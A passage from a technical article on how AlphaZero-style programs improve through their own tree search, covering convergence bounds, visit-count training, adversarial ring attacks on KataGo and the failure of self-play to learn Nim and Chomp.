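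With very long returns, γ^m approaches zero and the condition becomes γ^(H−1)(1 + 2/(1 − γ)) < 1. At a discount of 0.9 this requires the 30 steps mentioned earlier, and at 0.99 it requires 529. Shorter returns need somewhat more, for example 35 steps at 0.9 when m is 5. These are exact searches of every line of play, so no one would run the algorithm at that depth on a large problem. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it comes from a chain of worst-case inequalities. The theorem does not show what happens at practical search depths.

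The guarantee becomes weaker when a table gives way to linear function approximation, in which the value of a state is a weighted sum of its features, as in Tetris. Winnicki and Srikant then no longer prove convergence to the optimal values. They prove that the learned values end up within a certain distance of them, and that the policy's loss is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^{H-1}}{1-\gamma} \cdot \frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma^{H-1} - \kappa\,\dfrac{2\gamma^{H-1}}{1-\gamma}}$$

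where δ measures how badly the features can fit the values of the policies that the search produces, and κ is close to 1 when the returns are long. With κ = 1 and a discount of 0.9, the loss is at most about 87δ for a lookahead of 30 steps, 0.5δ for 40 and 0.13δ for 50. A deep enough search can thus make up for poor features, since the learned values enter only at the end of a long line of real rewards.

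This version does not explicitly require every state to keep appearing in training. The requirement is implicit in δ, which covers all states, although the program fits its weights only to those on its path. If the features extrapolate badly to the other states, δ is large and the bound is of little use. In Bertsekas's two-state cycle, the weight fitted state 1 almost perfectly but was wrong by 11 in state 2, which the system rarely visited.

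## How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero train on their own search

The Tetris programs of the 1990s looked one move ahead and had 22 weights to adjust. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search and stores what it learns in a deep neural network. It started from random play, without human games to imitate. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). AlphaZero is a slightly simpler form of the same algorithm.

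Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it expert iteration. The tree search is the expert, and the network is the apprentice. They published their first version, which had only a policy network, after DeepMind submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper appeared.

### One search, step by step

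AlphaZero's network takes a position as input and has two outputs. The first, **p**, gives a probability for each move. The second, v, estimates the final result for the player to move, on a scale where a win is 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

For every move a from every position s in its tree, the search stores the move's probability P from the network (its prior), the number of visits n so far, and the average value Q that those visits returned. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, set out the procedure. Each simulation starts at the root, which is the position on the board, and repeatedly takes the move with the highest score:

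$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + n(s,a)}$$

Here c is a constant, and N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the position. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high prior and few visits. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search takes that move and grows slowly while the search takes other moves.

When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds the position and runs the network on it once. The network's move probabilities become the priors for the moves from that position. The program passes the network's value estimate, v, back up the path to the root, changing its sign at each step because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Each move on the path gains a visit, and its Q becomes the average of all the values passed back through it. If the game has ended, the program uses the actual result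 instead of v. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations for each move it plays, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

This search backs up an average value at each choice, whereas an exact search would back up the best value. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) illustrates the difference with a one-player game. Going left ends the game with a value of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, between −3 and 2. If the simulations split evenly at the second choice, going right averages −0.5 and looks worse than going left. Once they concentrate on the better option, the average approaches 2 and going right correctly looks better. The average therefore approximates the maximum only after enough visits.

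### A position with three moves

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C priors of 70%, 20% and 10%. For simplicity, suppose every simulation returns 0 through A, 0.5 through B and −0.5 through C. Unvisited moves have Q = 0, c is 1, and the initial evaluation of the root counts as its first visit.

On the first simulation, the scores are simply the priors, so the search takes A. It takes A twice more. By the fourth simulation, the bonus for A has fallen to 0.7 × 2/4 = 0.35, while B, still unvisited, scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The search tries B, finds a value of 0.5, and stays with it for eight simulations in a row. It then goes back to A for one, because A's bonus has been growing in the meantime. The visits build up as follows:

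| Simulations | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 31 | 7 | 23 | 1 |
| 100 | 13 | 86 | 1 |

The prior policy gives the three moves probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. After 100 simulations, their shares of the search's visits are 13%, 86% and 1%. A player who chose moves from this position by visit share rather than by the prior would average about 0.43 instead of 0.05.

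### What the network learns from

The program plays both sides of a game, running a new search at every turn. For the first moves of the game it samples each move in proportion to the visits, and after that it plays the most visited move. When the game ends with result z, every position in it becomes a training example with two targets. The visit shares, written **π**, are the target for the network's move probabilities, and z, from the point of view of the player to move, is the target for v. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the loss that training minimises:

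$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c'\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. If v was 0.1 and the player won, this term is 0.81. The second term is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. In the example above, the cross-entropy is 1.45 before training and could fall to 0.44. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small, and c′ sets its strength.

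Anthony and colleagues tested whether visit shares make a better training target than the chosen move alone. They used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They trained two networks on the same 100,000 searched positions, one on the chosen moves and the other on the visit shares. Both networks mispredicted the chosen move about 47% of the time, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. On the Elo scale, a 200-point gap gives the stronger player a 75% chance of winning. When two moves are nearly equal, the search divides its visits between them, so a network that predicts the wrong one is penalized only slightly. Training can then give priority to positions where the choice matters.

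Using the network to guide the search had a much larger effect. When the best of these networks gave a bonus to the moves it preferred, the search won 97% of its games against the same search without the bonus. A search with twice as many simulations and no bonus won only 56%.

As a safeguard, AlphaGo Zero tested the new network against the best one so far after each round of training, and used it for self-play only if it won more than 55% of the games. AlphaZero has no such test. It updates a single network continually and always generates games with the latest version. It still won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. It searched 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million.

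### Strength with and without the search

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives the fully trained AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185. The same network reached 3,055 when it played from its move probabilities without search. That is slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the earliest version of AlphaGo in the comparison, which did use search.

If the network could reproduce the search's choices perfectly and the loop had reached a fixed point, searching would add nothing. After 40 days of training, search still added 2,130 rating points. The network might have learned part of this improvement with further training, and part may come from calculation that no single pass through a network of that size can replace. The ratings alone are not enough to determine how much each contributes. A distilled network can come much closer to matching the search when the search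 is weaker. After three more batches of data, the Hex network of Anthony and colleagues won 87 of 162 games against the plain tree search it had learned to imitate.

### The theorem's conditions in AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero meet two of the conditions for policy improvement exactly. Their search uses the real rules of the game, so its model of what each move leads to is correct. Their reward is the result of the game, which the rules define and training cannot alter. For a program meant to win, this reward also matches the intended objective, so value error is the main remaining source of drift.

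The other conditions hold only approximately. The network's values are estimates, its move probabilities do not fully reproduce the search, and it trains only on positions from the program's own games. Evaluation relies on the winners of self-play games, which *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes as samples of the value function. Trudeau and Bowling point out that concentrating visits on the moves with the highest Q improves the policy if the search values are accurate enough.

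Those values come largely from positions that the program never plays. A search of 1,600 simulations can evaluate up to 1,600 positions for one move, but only the positions reached in the game receive a result to learn from. Random noise in the root's priors and the sampling of early moves add some variety to these positions, but late in a game the program nearly always plays the most visited move.

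Trudeau and Bowling built a variant of AlphaZero called Go-Exploit that starts many self-play games from an archive of earlier positions. In two of its versions, the archive includes positions that had appeared only inside a search. Go-Exploit learned from fewer samples than AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go, which suggests that limited coverage of positions slows AlphaZero's learning. Shorter games could also explain the improvement, because games that start midway yield more independent results for the same amount of play.

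#### Why the finished game matters

In the four-state counterexample, one round of training multiplied the largest value error by 1.18. Half of that factor came from the old, wrong estimate that the evaluation inserted at the end of the training target when it stopped after five steps. AlphaZero's value target contains no such estimate, because AlphaZero plays each game to the end and the rules determine the result. If the evaluation in the counterexample also ran to the end, the factor would drop to 0.59.

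Estimates still affect training through the search. They determine the visit shares, which become the policy target, and the moves the program plays, and therefore the result it trains on. A wrong value can lead to a bad move, but the result then reflects what actually followed from that move.

Game results are noisy value targets. Each game yields a single result, which all its positions share. If a player wins 60% of games from some position and loses the rest, the correct value is 0.2, but each game gives a target of 1 or −1, and the average of 100 games still has a standard error of about 0.1.

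#### Why the discounted bounds do not apply

The error bounds for approximate policy iteration have 1 − γ in the denominator, where γ is the discount factor. AlphaZero does not discount (γ = 1), since a win counts the same after 40 moves as after 80, so these bounds are infinite. A finite bound has to rely on the finite length of a game instead of discounting.

Suppose the learned values lie within e of the result of perfect play in every position. A one-step greedy choice can then lose at most 2e, so a player with T moves left loses at most 2eT, even against a perfect opponent. If the game's only results are −1, 0 and 1 and e is below one half, the estimates rank every winning move above every drawing one and every drawing move above every losing one, so the greedy player makes no mistakes. This requirement is much weaker than the discounted bounds suggest, but it must hold in every position,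 which no one can check in Go.

### Improving against an opponent that also improves

The policy improvement theorem assumes a fixed environment. In self-play, the opponent is part of the environment, and the opponent changes whenever the network does. A new version that beats the previous one may not beat the version before that. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always switches to the best response to their previous strategy goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, even though each strategy beats the one before it.

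In chess and Go, unlike rock-paper-scissors, the players move in turn and see the whole board. Each position therefore has a definite value under perfect play by both sides, and a player can choose moves that do well against any reply. A full search of the game would find those moves whoever the opponent was. Anthony and colleagues say that search keeps plans from overfitting to the current opponent because it considers several possible replies. In Hex, their policies improved at every iteration, with little variation between training runs.

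Self-play exposes a mistake only if the search finds the reply that exploits it. AlphaZero considers the opponent's replies in proportion to their priors and estimated values, which come from the same network that chooses its own moves. If the network gives a strong reply a low prior and also misjudges the position after it, neither side plays the reply in training, so the mistake causes no losses. A different opponent could still exploit it. AlphaGo Zero's test against its previous best player would not reveal such a weakness either, since both players may share it.

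A clear benefit of self-play is that the opponent is always about as strong as the program, so both players have a realistic chance of winning and the results carry information about which moves helped. A beginner who played only against a champion would lose every game and learn little.

### What the visit counts approximate

DeepMind's researchers designed the selection rule by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, later showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. Among all probability distributions y over the moves, find the one that maximises

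$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}\;\mathrm{KL}(P, y)$$

The first term is the average value of the moves, and the second is a penalty for differing from the prior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows without limit as y's probability for a move approaches zero while the prior's stays positive.

Frankston and Howard give a short derivation. The search always takes the move with the highest score, and taking it lowers its bonus, so over many simulations the scores even out. Let u be the common score that all moves approach. For large N, the bonus for a move with visit share y(a) is close to cP(a)/(√N · y(a)). Setting each score equal to u gives

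$$y(a) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}} \cdot \frac{P(a)}{u - Q(a)}$$

with u chosen so that the shares add up to 1. The same equation marks the maximum of the penalised problem. For the three-move position after 100 simulations, u is about 0.523 and the formula gives shares of 13.4%, 85.7% and 1.0%. The search's visits were 13, 86 and 1.

With more simulations, the penalty weakens and the policy moves further from the prior. At 1,000 simulations, the formula gives B about 95%. A gets most of the rest, and A's share falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N without reaching zero.

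This view also explains when the search improves the policy. The prior, which is the network's own policy, is one of the candidates y and has zero penalty. The exact solution must score at least as well after its penalty is subtracted, so its average Q under the search's values is at least as high as the prior's. Whether it is actually a better policy depends on how accurate those values are.

#### Too few simulations

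This guarantee does not extend to visit counts when the search is short. In the three-move position, the first three simulations all went to A. A policy based on those visits always plays A and gets 0, while the prior would have averaged 0.05. The search made the policy worse because it never tried B, even though every value it returned was correct.

Grill and colleagues give three reasons for such losses. A search that discovers a good move late may need many more visits before the counts reflect it. When there are few visits, the visit shares can take only a few values. And a move that the search never tries cannot gain probability, however good it is. They propose replacing the visit shares with the exact solution of the penalised problem. In their experiments on Atari games and continuous control, this outperformed the original, particularly with few simulations.

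*Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) fixes the problem in another way. Its variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's prior probability. The move with the highest sum is then an exact random draw from the prior, and the moves with the k highest sums are k draws without replacement. The search evaluates only those k moves, adds to each sum a term that increases with the move's value, and chooses the move with the highest total.

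The choice can't be worse on average than a draw from the prior. The move with the highest sum before evaluation is such a draw, and another move can replace it only if its value is higher. In the three-move position, a program that draws two candidates and always takes the better one averages about 0.34 after two evaluations. The argument holds only if the values are right. If the network overrates C, the same procedure will choose C more often than a draw from the prior would.

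### Does play correct a wrong value?

Alex Mennen argued in 2018 that a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's can be very good at pursuing the wrong objective. If its value network rated positions arbitrarily, it would play capably towards highly rated positions rather than towards a win. This also happens to some extent in ordinary training, because the network overrates some bad positions and the search favours moves that lead to them.

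Mennen answered that training corrects the mistake as it goes. The program reaches the overrated position, loses more games from there than the network predicted, and lowers its estimate of the position's value. The search thus makes the player stronger and brings it closer to the goal of winning. Distillation loses a little of both gains because the network only approximates the search, but the loop makes progress as long as the next search gains more than distillation lost.

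The argument works for overrated positions, for the same reason that the two-state system recovered from overestimating B. The correction is stronger in AlphaZero because it plays games to the end, and the final result that lowers the estimate isn't calculated from other estimates.

Underrated positions are harder to correct because the program avoids them. Suppose that in the three-move position B is really worth 0.5, but the network rates the position after it at −0.5. The search tries B on its fourth simulation, gets −0.5, and does not return until the 39th. The result of that second visit depends on how far the error extends.

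If the network's value estimate is wrong only for the position directly after B, the second visit to B goes one move deeper and returns 0.5. B's average rises to 0, and the search immediately visits B again. Within a few visits B has the highest value, so the search has corrected the error without any training.

If the network also misjudges the later positions, every visit returns −0.5. B then receives about 15 of 1,600 visits, just under 1%. Training moves B's prior from 20% towards 1%, and the next search visits it even less. If the position comes up in the opening, B can still be played, because the program samples early moves according to their visit shares. *Learning to Play* gives AlphaGo Zero's number of games per iteration as 25,000. If every game passed through this position, a move with a 1% share would be played in about 250 of them. Later in the game, the program plays the most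 visited move, so B may never be played.

Self-play does not remove this difficulty. A position with Black to move arises only after a move by White, so if the network underrates it for White, White avoids it. The same error overrates the position for Black, but Black cannot make the move into it. Play therefore most reliably corrects errors that make the player who enters a position too optimistic.

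### Accurate values without a tree search

If search corrects values only where the program plays, it may contribute little to learning them. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, compared AlphaZero with a program that trains without tree search. For each position, this program evaluates the position after each legal move, reverses the sign of each value because the opponent moves next, and uses the highest result as the training target. It plays the move with the highest result 70% of the time and a random move the other 30%.

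The method bootstraps from one move to the next, uses a neural network, and learns from data generated by a policy other than the one it evaluates. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad because it can make values diverge. However, every line of play ends in a result set by the rules. If the values are stored in a table and every position is updated in each round, correct values reach the starting position of a game of at most h moves in at most h rounds.

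Boige and colleagues chose Connect Four, with about 10^12 positions, and 7×7 Hex, with about 10^22, because an oracle, a program that plays perfectly, could supply the correct values for both. They compared AlphaZero, trained with 32 to 512 simulations a move, with a method that uses no tree search, and gave both the same number of training examples and network updates. The method without tree search reached a lower average value error than AlphaZero at every search budget in both games. None of its 20 training runs on either game diverged.

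It then played against AlphaZero, looking only one move ahead while AlphaZero ran 512 simulations per move. On a scale from −1 (losing every game) to 1 (winning every game), it scored −0.09 in Connect Four and 0.38 in Hex. Hex has no draws, so 0.38 means it won 69% of games. It needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, compared with 512 for AlphaZero. Training for Connect Four took roughly two hours, compared with two days for the strongest AlphaZero, though the machines differed.

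Some of the gap in value error may come from what each network learns to predict. AlphaZero's value target is the result of its own games, including the exploratory moves that sometimes throw away a win. The value-iteration target is meant to match the result of perfect play, which is what the oracle gives. The gap still matters in practice. When Boige and colleagues kept AlphaZero's search and move probabilities but replaced its values with the value-iteration network's, the program made fewer mistakes, measured against the oracle, at every search budget.

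They suggest that alternating between players helps keep the values stable. The maximum of noisy estimates tends to be too high. In a one-player problem, such errors add up as they pass from state to state, but in these games an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other one move earlier, so successive errors may partly cancel. They did not test this hypothesis separately. If it is right, the stability may not carry over to problems with a single decision-maker.

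Looking one move ahead was no longer enough in larger games. In Othello and 9×9 Go, the program lost to MiniZero, an independent implementation of AlphaZero that used 200 simulations a move. But when Boige and colleagues used the program's values in MiniZero's search, MiniZero became stronger in both games. In these experiments, tree search was not necessary for learning useful values, but it still helped choose moves. The experiments did not include full-size Go or chess, and neither game has an oracle that could measure the quality of the values.

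## Go programs that simple attacks beat, and games such as Nim that are not learned

No program can give the correct value of every position in full-size Go, but an opponent trained to find a program's mistakes can expose some of them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an opponent against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learns through the same loop as AlphaZero. Its model and reward are correct because the rules of Go determine what each move leads to and who has won. Any failure must therefore come from the learning. The opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it loses to human amateurs.

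### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo so that it could not adapt. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. It started from a random network and learned much as AlphaZero does, with two changes. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During search, it sampled KataGo's replies from KataGo's move probabilities.

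An untrained attacker would lose every game to the full KataGo, so its training began against an early version that did not search. Whenever the attacker won often enough, it faced a later version, and eventually versions that searched more.

The first attacker used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while stray stones of the attacker lay inside KataGo's territory. Human players would normally remove such stones as dead, but the scoring rule for computer Go leaves them on the board and gives no points for the territory around them. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

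The researchers trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, and it found a different weakness. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large group that closes into a ring, usually around a small group of the attacker's own stones. It then fills the empty points next to the ring and captures the whole group, which decides the game. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

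The attack also works against KataGo without the passing rule. The attacker ran 600 simulations for each move, while KataGo's search varied:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but it takes a great deal of computation. Between the second row and the last, KataGo searches about 2,400 times as much, and its own win rate rises from 2.7% to 28%. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search probably helps so little because the positions at the ends of its lines are scored by the same network that misjudges the ring. The search can correct the error only along lines that run far enough for the network to recognise the capture.

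People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, learned it from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading programs. The trained attacker did less well against unfamiliar opponents, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make, so it kept mispredicting these programs' moves.

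### Why self-play did not correct the error

KataGo overrates its position when it has a ring of stones. Losses would normally correct this error, but in self-play the opponent makes the same error and so does not try to capture the ring. The ring's owner then wins, and training on that result reinforces the wrong value.

The policy improvement theorem requires improvement in every state the new policy might reach. This condition fails here because an unfamiliar opponent can lead the program into states that its training never covered.

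From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to defend it against the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which such an attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo network that used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, increasing its total training computation by about half, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 simulations per move. At 100,000 simulations, it won 7 of 40 games. The attacker still captured rings, though it built them slightly differently.

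### Three defences against new attackers

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more thorough defences would hold. They trained new attackers against each finished program, because a defence that stops only known attacks offers little protection.

The first defence was longer training on hand-picked ring positions. The official KataGo networks of December 2023 and May 2024 had trained on these for at least twice as long as the network that Wang and colleagues attacked. The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training an attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods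 of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local test of whether a group is safe, which might fail on large groups.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
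| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks moves this rule forbids.

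The defences had some effect. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers nearly every time, and the separately trained attacker rarely won when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. But the separately trained attacker had used less than 5% of the computation spent on the program it attacked, and the ninth-round attacker had used 26%. Finding attacks was also the slow part of the defence, because the attacker used 18 times as much computation as KataGo over the nine rounds.

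The transformer result weakens the explanation based on local tests. The program learned only from its own games and reached roughly the level of top human players, but it had the same weakness. At 512 simulations, it lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never played against it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause. They suspect self-play, in which a program only plays against an opponent that chooses moves exactly as it does. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or another design, would avoid the problem.

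Limited coverage explains how the error originally survived. It explains less fully why KataGo still lost to slightly different rings after the defences, when it had already seen many. Human players find the variants about equally easy to handle. The network seems to have learned to deal with particular rings without learning the general fact that a ring can be captured.

### Nim and its winning rule

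Training a policy on its own search results fails on some games that a child could learn to play perfectly. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position. Chess and Go are partisan games, because each player has their own pieces.

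To find the winning move, write the heap sizes in binary and check whether each column has an odd or even number of ones. Writing 1 for odd and 0 for even gives the exclusive-or of the heap sizes, or nim-sum. The player to move loses against perfect play if the nim-sum is zero and can win otherwise. Here is the calculation for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
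| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 11, so the player to move can win. To make every column even, the player must change one heap's digits in the eights, twos and ones columns. Doing this to the heap of 9 turns 1001 into 0010, or 2, so the player removes seven counters. The same change would make any other heap larger, so this is the only winning move.

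The rule works because when all columns are even, any move changes one heap and so makes at least one column odd. The other player can always make the columns even again by reducing a heap that has a one in the leftmost odd column. The empty board also has all columns even, a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last counter.

### AlphaZero's training applied to Nim

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game added another of 13. With five heaps, the move the network rated highest was right far more often than a random choice. This advantage shrank with six heaps and almost vanished with seven, even though the seven-heap game has only 645,120 positions.

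The value network's accuracy also fell, from 90% with five heaps to just over 60% with six and about 50% with seven. With five heaps, a network that always predicted a win for the player to move would also be right 90% of the time, because by the nim-sum rule 384 of the 3,840 positions are losses for that player. The results for moves are therefore better evidence of what the network learned.

In the position worked out above, the network gave 97.4% of its probability to removing eight counters from the largest heap, which loses. The search soon found that this move was bad, but it didn't find the right move, which was to remove seven counters. It visited that move once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in more than four million. If the first visit had returned a high value, the search would have gone straight back to the move, so the value network must also have given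 the resulting position too low a value.

Search did correct a similar mistake with six heaps, where the network was less confident. The network's top-rated move was a losing one, with a probability of 47.4%. The only winning move had 0.3% of the visits after 1,024 simulations, 54% after 65,536 and 99% after four million. With seven heaps, the network gave every opening move almost the same probability and a value near zero. After four million simulations, two of the winning moves, taking 7 from the heap of 11 and taking 11 from the heap of 13, each had about 1% of the visits. An even split over all 49 moves would have given them 2% each.

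A loop in this state cannot improve much. During training on seven heaps, the program ran 100 simulations per move, about two for each possible opening move. If the values from these simulations are close to noise, the visit shares contain little information, and the next network learns little by copying them.

### Why parity is hard to learn

Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each binary digit of the nim-sum is a parity. Changing any bit changes the parity, so the parity can't be predicted if even one bit is hidden. In chess and Go, a player who can see most of the board usually has a good idea of who is ahead. The training loop can therefore start with a rough rule about material or territory and improve it, but a rough rule for parity is no better than a guess.

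Self-play training makes this harder because the players are weak at first and often lose from winning positions, so many positions get the wrong label. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) reports experiments in which a modest share of wrong labels left models no better than guessing at the parity of moderately long strings. It also notes that a chess or Go network can do without parity in positions that depend on it, since a short search will usually find the move.

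Zhou and Riis ran two controls on the five-heap board. In one, they replaced the network with a lookup table, which stores a separate entry for each position and doesn't generalise. The table chose the right move about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the network, so the training loop can work on Nim. In the other, they gave each player separate heaps. The best strategy is then to remove one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds. This result is weaker evidence about parity, because the new game is easier in every respect.

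Riis (2024) proved in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* that one class of networks cannot play Nim perfectly on boards of every size. These networks have a fixed number of layers, weights and thresholds within fixed limits, and a size that grows only polynomially with the board. Each unit can then switch on in response to a bounded number of inputs, and a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers can reproduce the network. Mathematicians showed in the 1980s that such circuits cannot compute parity for inputs of unlimited length.

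To always find a winning move in Nim when one exists, a network must compute a parity over the whole board. Suppose one heap has two counters and every other heap has one or none. The only winning move is to take both counters from the heap of two if the number of one-counter heaps is even, and to take one if it is odd.

The proof doesn't cover the programs that failed. Ordinary networks can have thresholds that grow with the size of the input, which is enough to compute parity, and seven heaps is a fixed size. Zhou and Riis chose a recurrent network, which reads its input piece by piece, because it can represent parity in principle. The theorem requires the policy class to contain the improved policy, and Riis's restricted class does not. The class used in the experiments probably did, but training failed to find the policy, which has the same effect on the loop.

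Riis also looked for ways round the obstacle, such as giving the network the previous position as well as the current one. If a player has just left a nim-sum of zero, the opponent's move changes one heap, and the right reply only has to cancel that change. A network given both positions can work out this reply without computing parity over the whole board. In a test with 20 heaps and a million labelled examples, a network given both positions learned to reply correctly, while one given only the current position mostly failed. These networks were trained on correct answers, so the test doesn't show whether self-play would find the same method.

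#### Chomp, with and without correct answers

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tried a similar idea in full self-play on Chomp, another impartial game. Players take turns picking a square from a grid and removing it with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. On square boards, the first player can win by reducing the grid to one row and one column of equal length and then mirroring the opponent's moves. AlphaZero played the sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards perfectly. No such shortcut exists on 9×10 and 10×11 boards. In positions there that the player to move could win, AlphaZero's moves agreed with a perfect solver 61% and 47% of the time, respectively, and its first move was wrong in every game. Showing the network several recent positions did not help.

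Adding the solver's moves to the training targets, while leaving the search and self-play unchanged, raised agreement to 95% on the 9×10 board. On the 10×11 board the program made no mistakes in 60 games, although it still chose wrongly in 6 of 35 positions reached by random moves. So a network of this kind can represent far better play than self-play alone had taught it. For Chomp at least, the quality of the training signal limited play more than the network's capacity did.

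### When the two outputs of one network disagree

A program can also play perfectly while its value estimates are badly wrong. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it and Connect Four. Ordinary tic-tac-toe is small enough to check the network's value estimate against the true outcome in every legal position. The trained program drew against a perfect opponent. But in some positions the value output confidently predicted a loss when the player to move could win, sometimes even while the policy output picked the winning move.

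AlphaZero's loss function allows this because it penalises errors in the two outputs separately, with no term for disagreement between them. The value errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. When Grupen and colleagues started training games from random positions, the very large errors disappeared. In this game, then, the condition that fails is that values must be accurate away from the path of play, and training on a wider range of positions restores it.

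To measure disagreement, they turned the values into a second policy. If v(s, a) is the network's value for the position after move a, from the point of view of the player who makes it, that policy is

$$\pi_v(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{v(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s,b)}}$$

They call the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the search's visit shares to this policy the misalignment. This score can be above zero even when there is no contradiction. Suppose one of ten moves wins, the other nine lose, and every value is correct. The formula gives the winning move only 45%, so a search that always chooses that move has a misalignment of 0.80. This may be why the program trained from random positions had better values but a higher misalignment than ordinary AlphaZero.

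Their remedy, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. The program sometimes chooses its move from π_v, so that bad values affect its play and produce results that correct them. It also adds a rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copy of each position to the training data, picking the copy whose value differs most from the original's. In tic-tac-toe, these changes halved the misalignment and cut the average squared error on poorly covered positions from 1.44 to 0.64, out of a maximum of 4.

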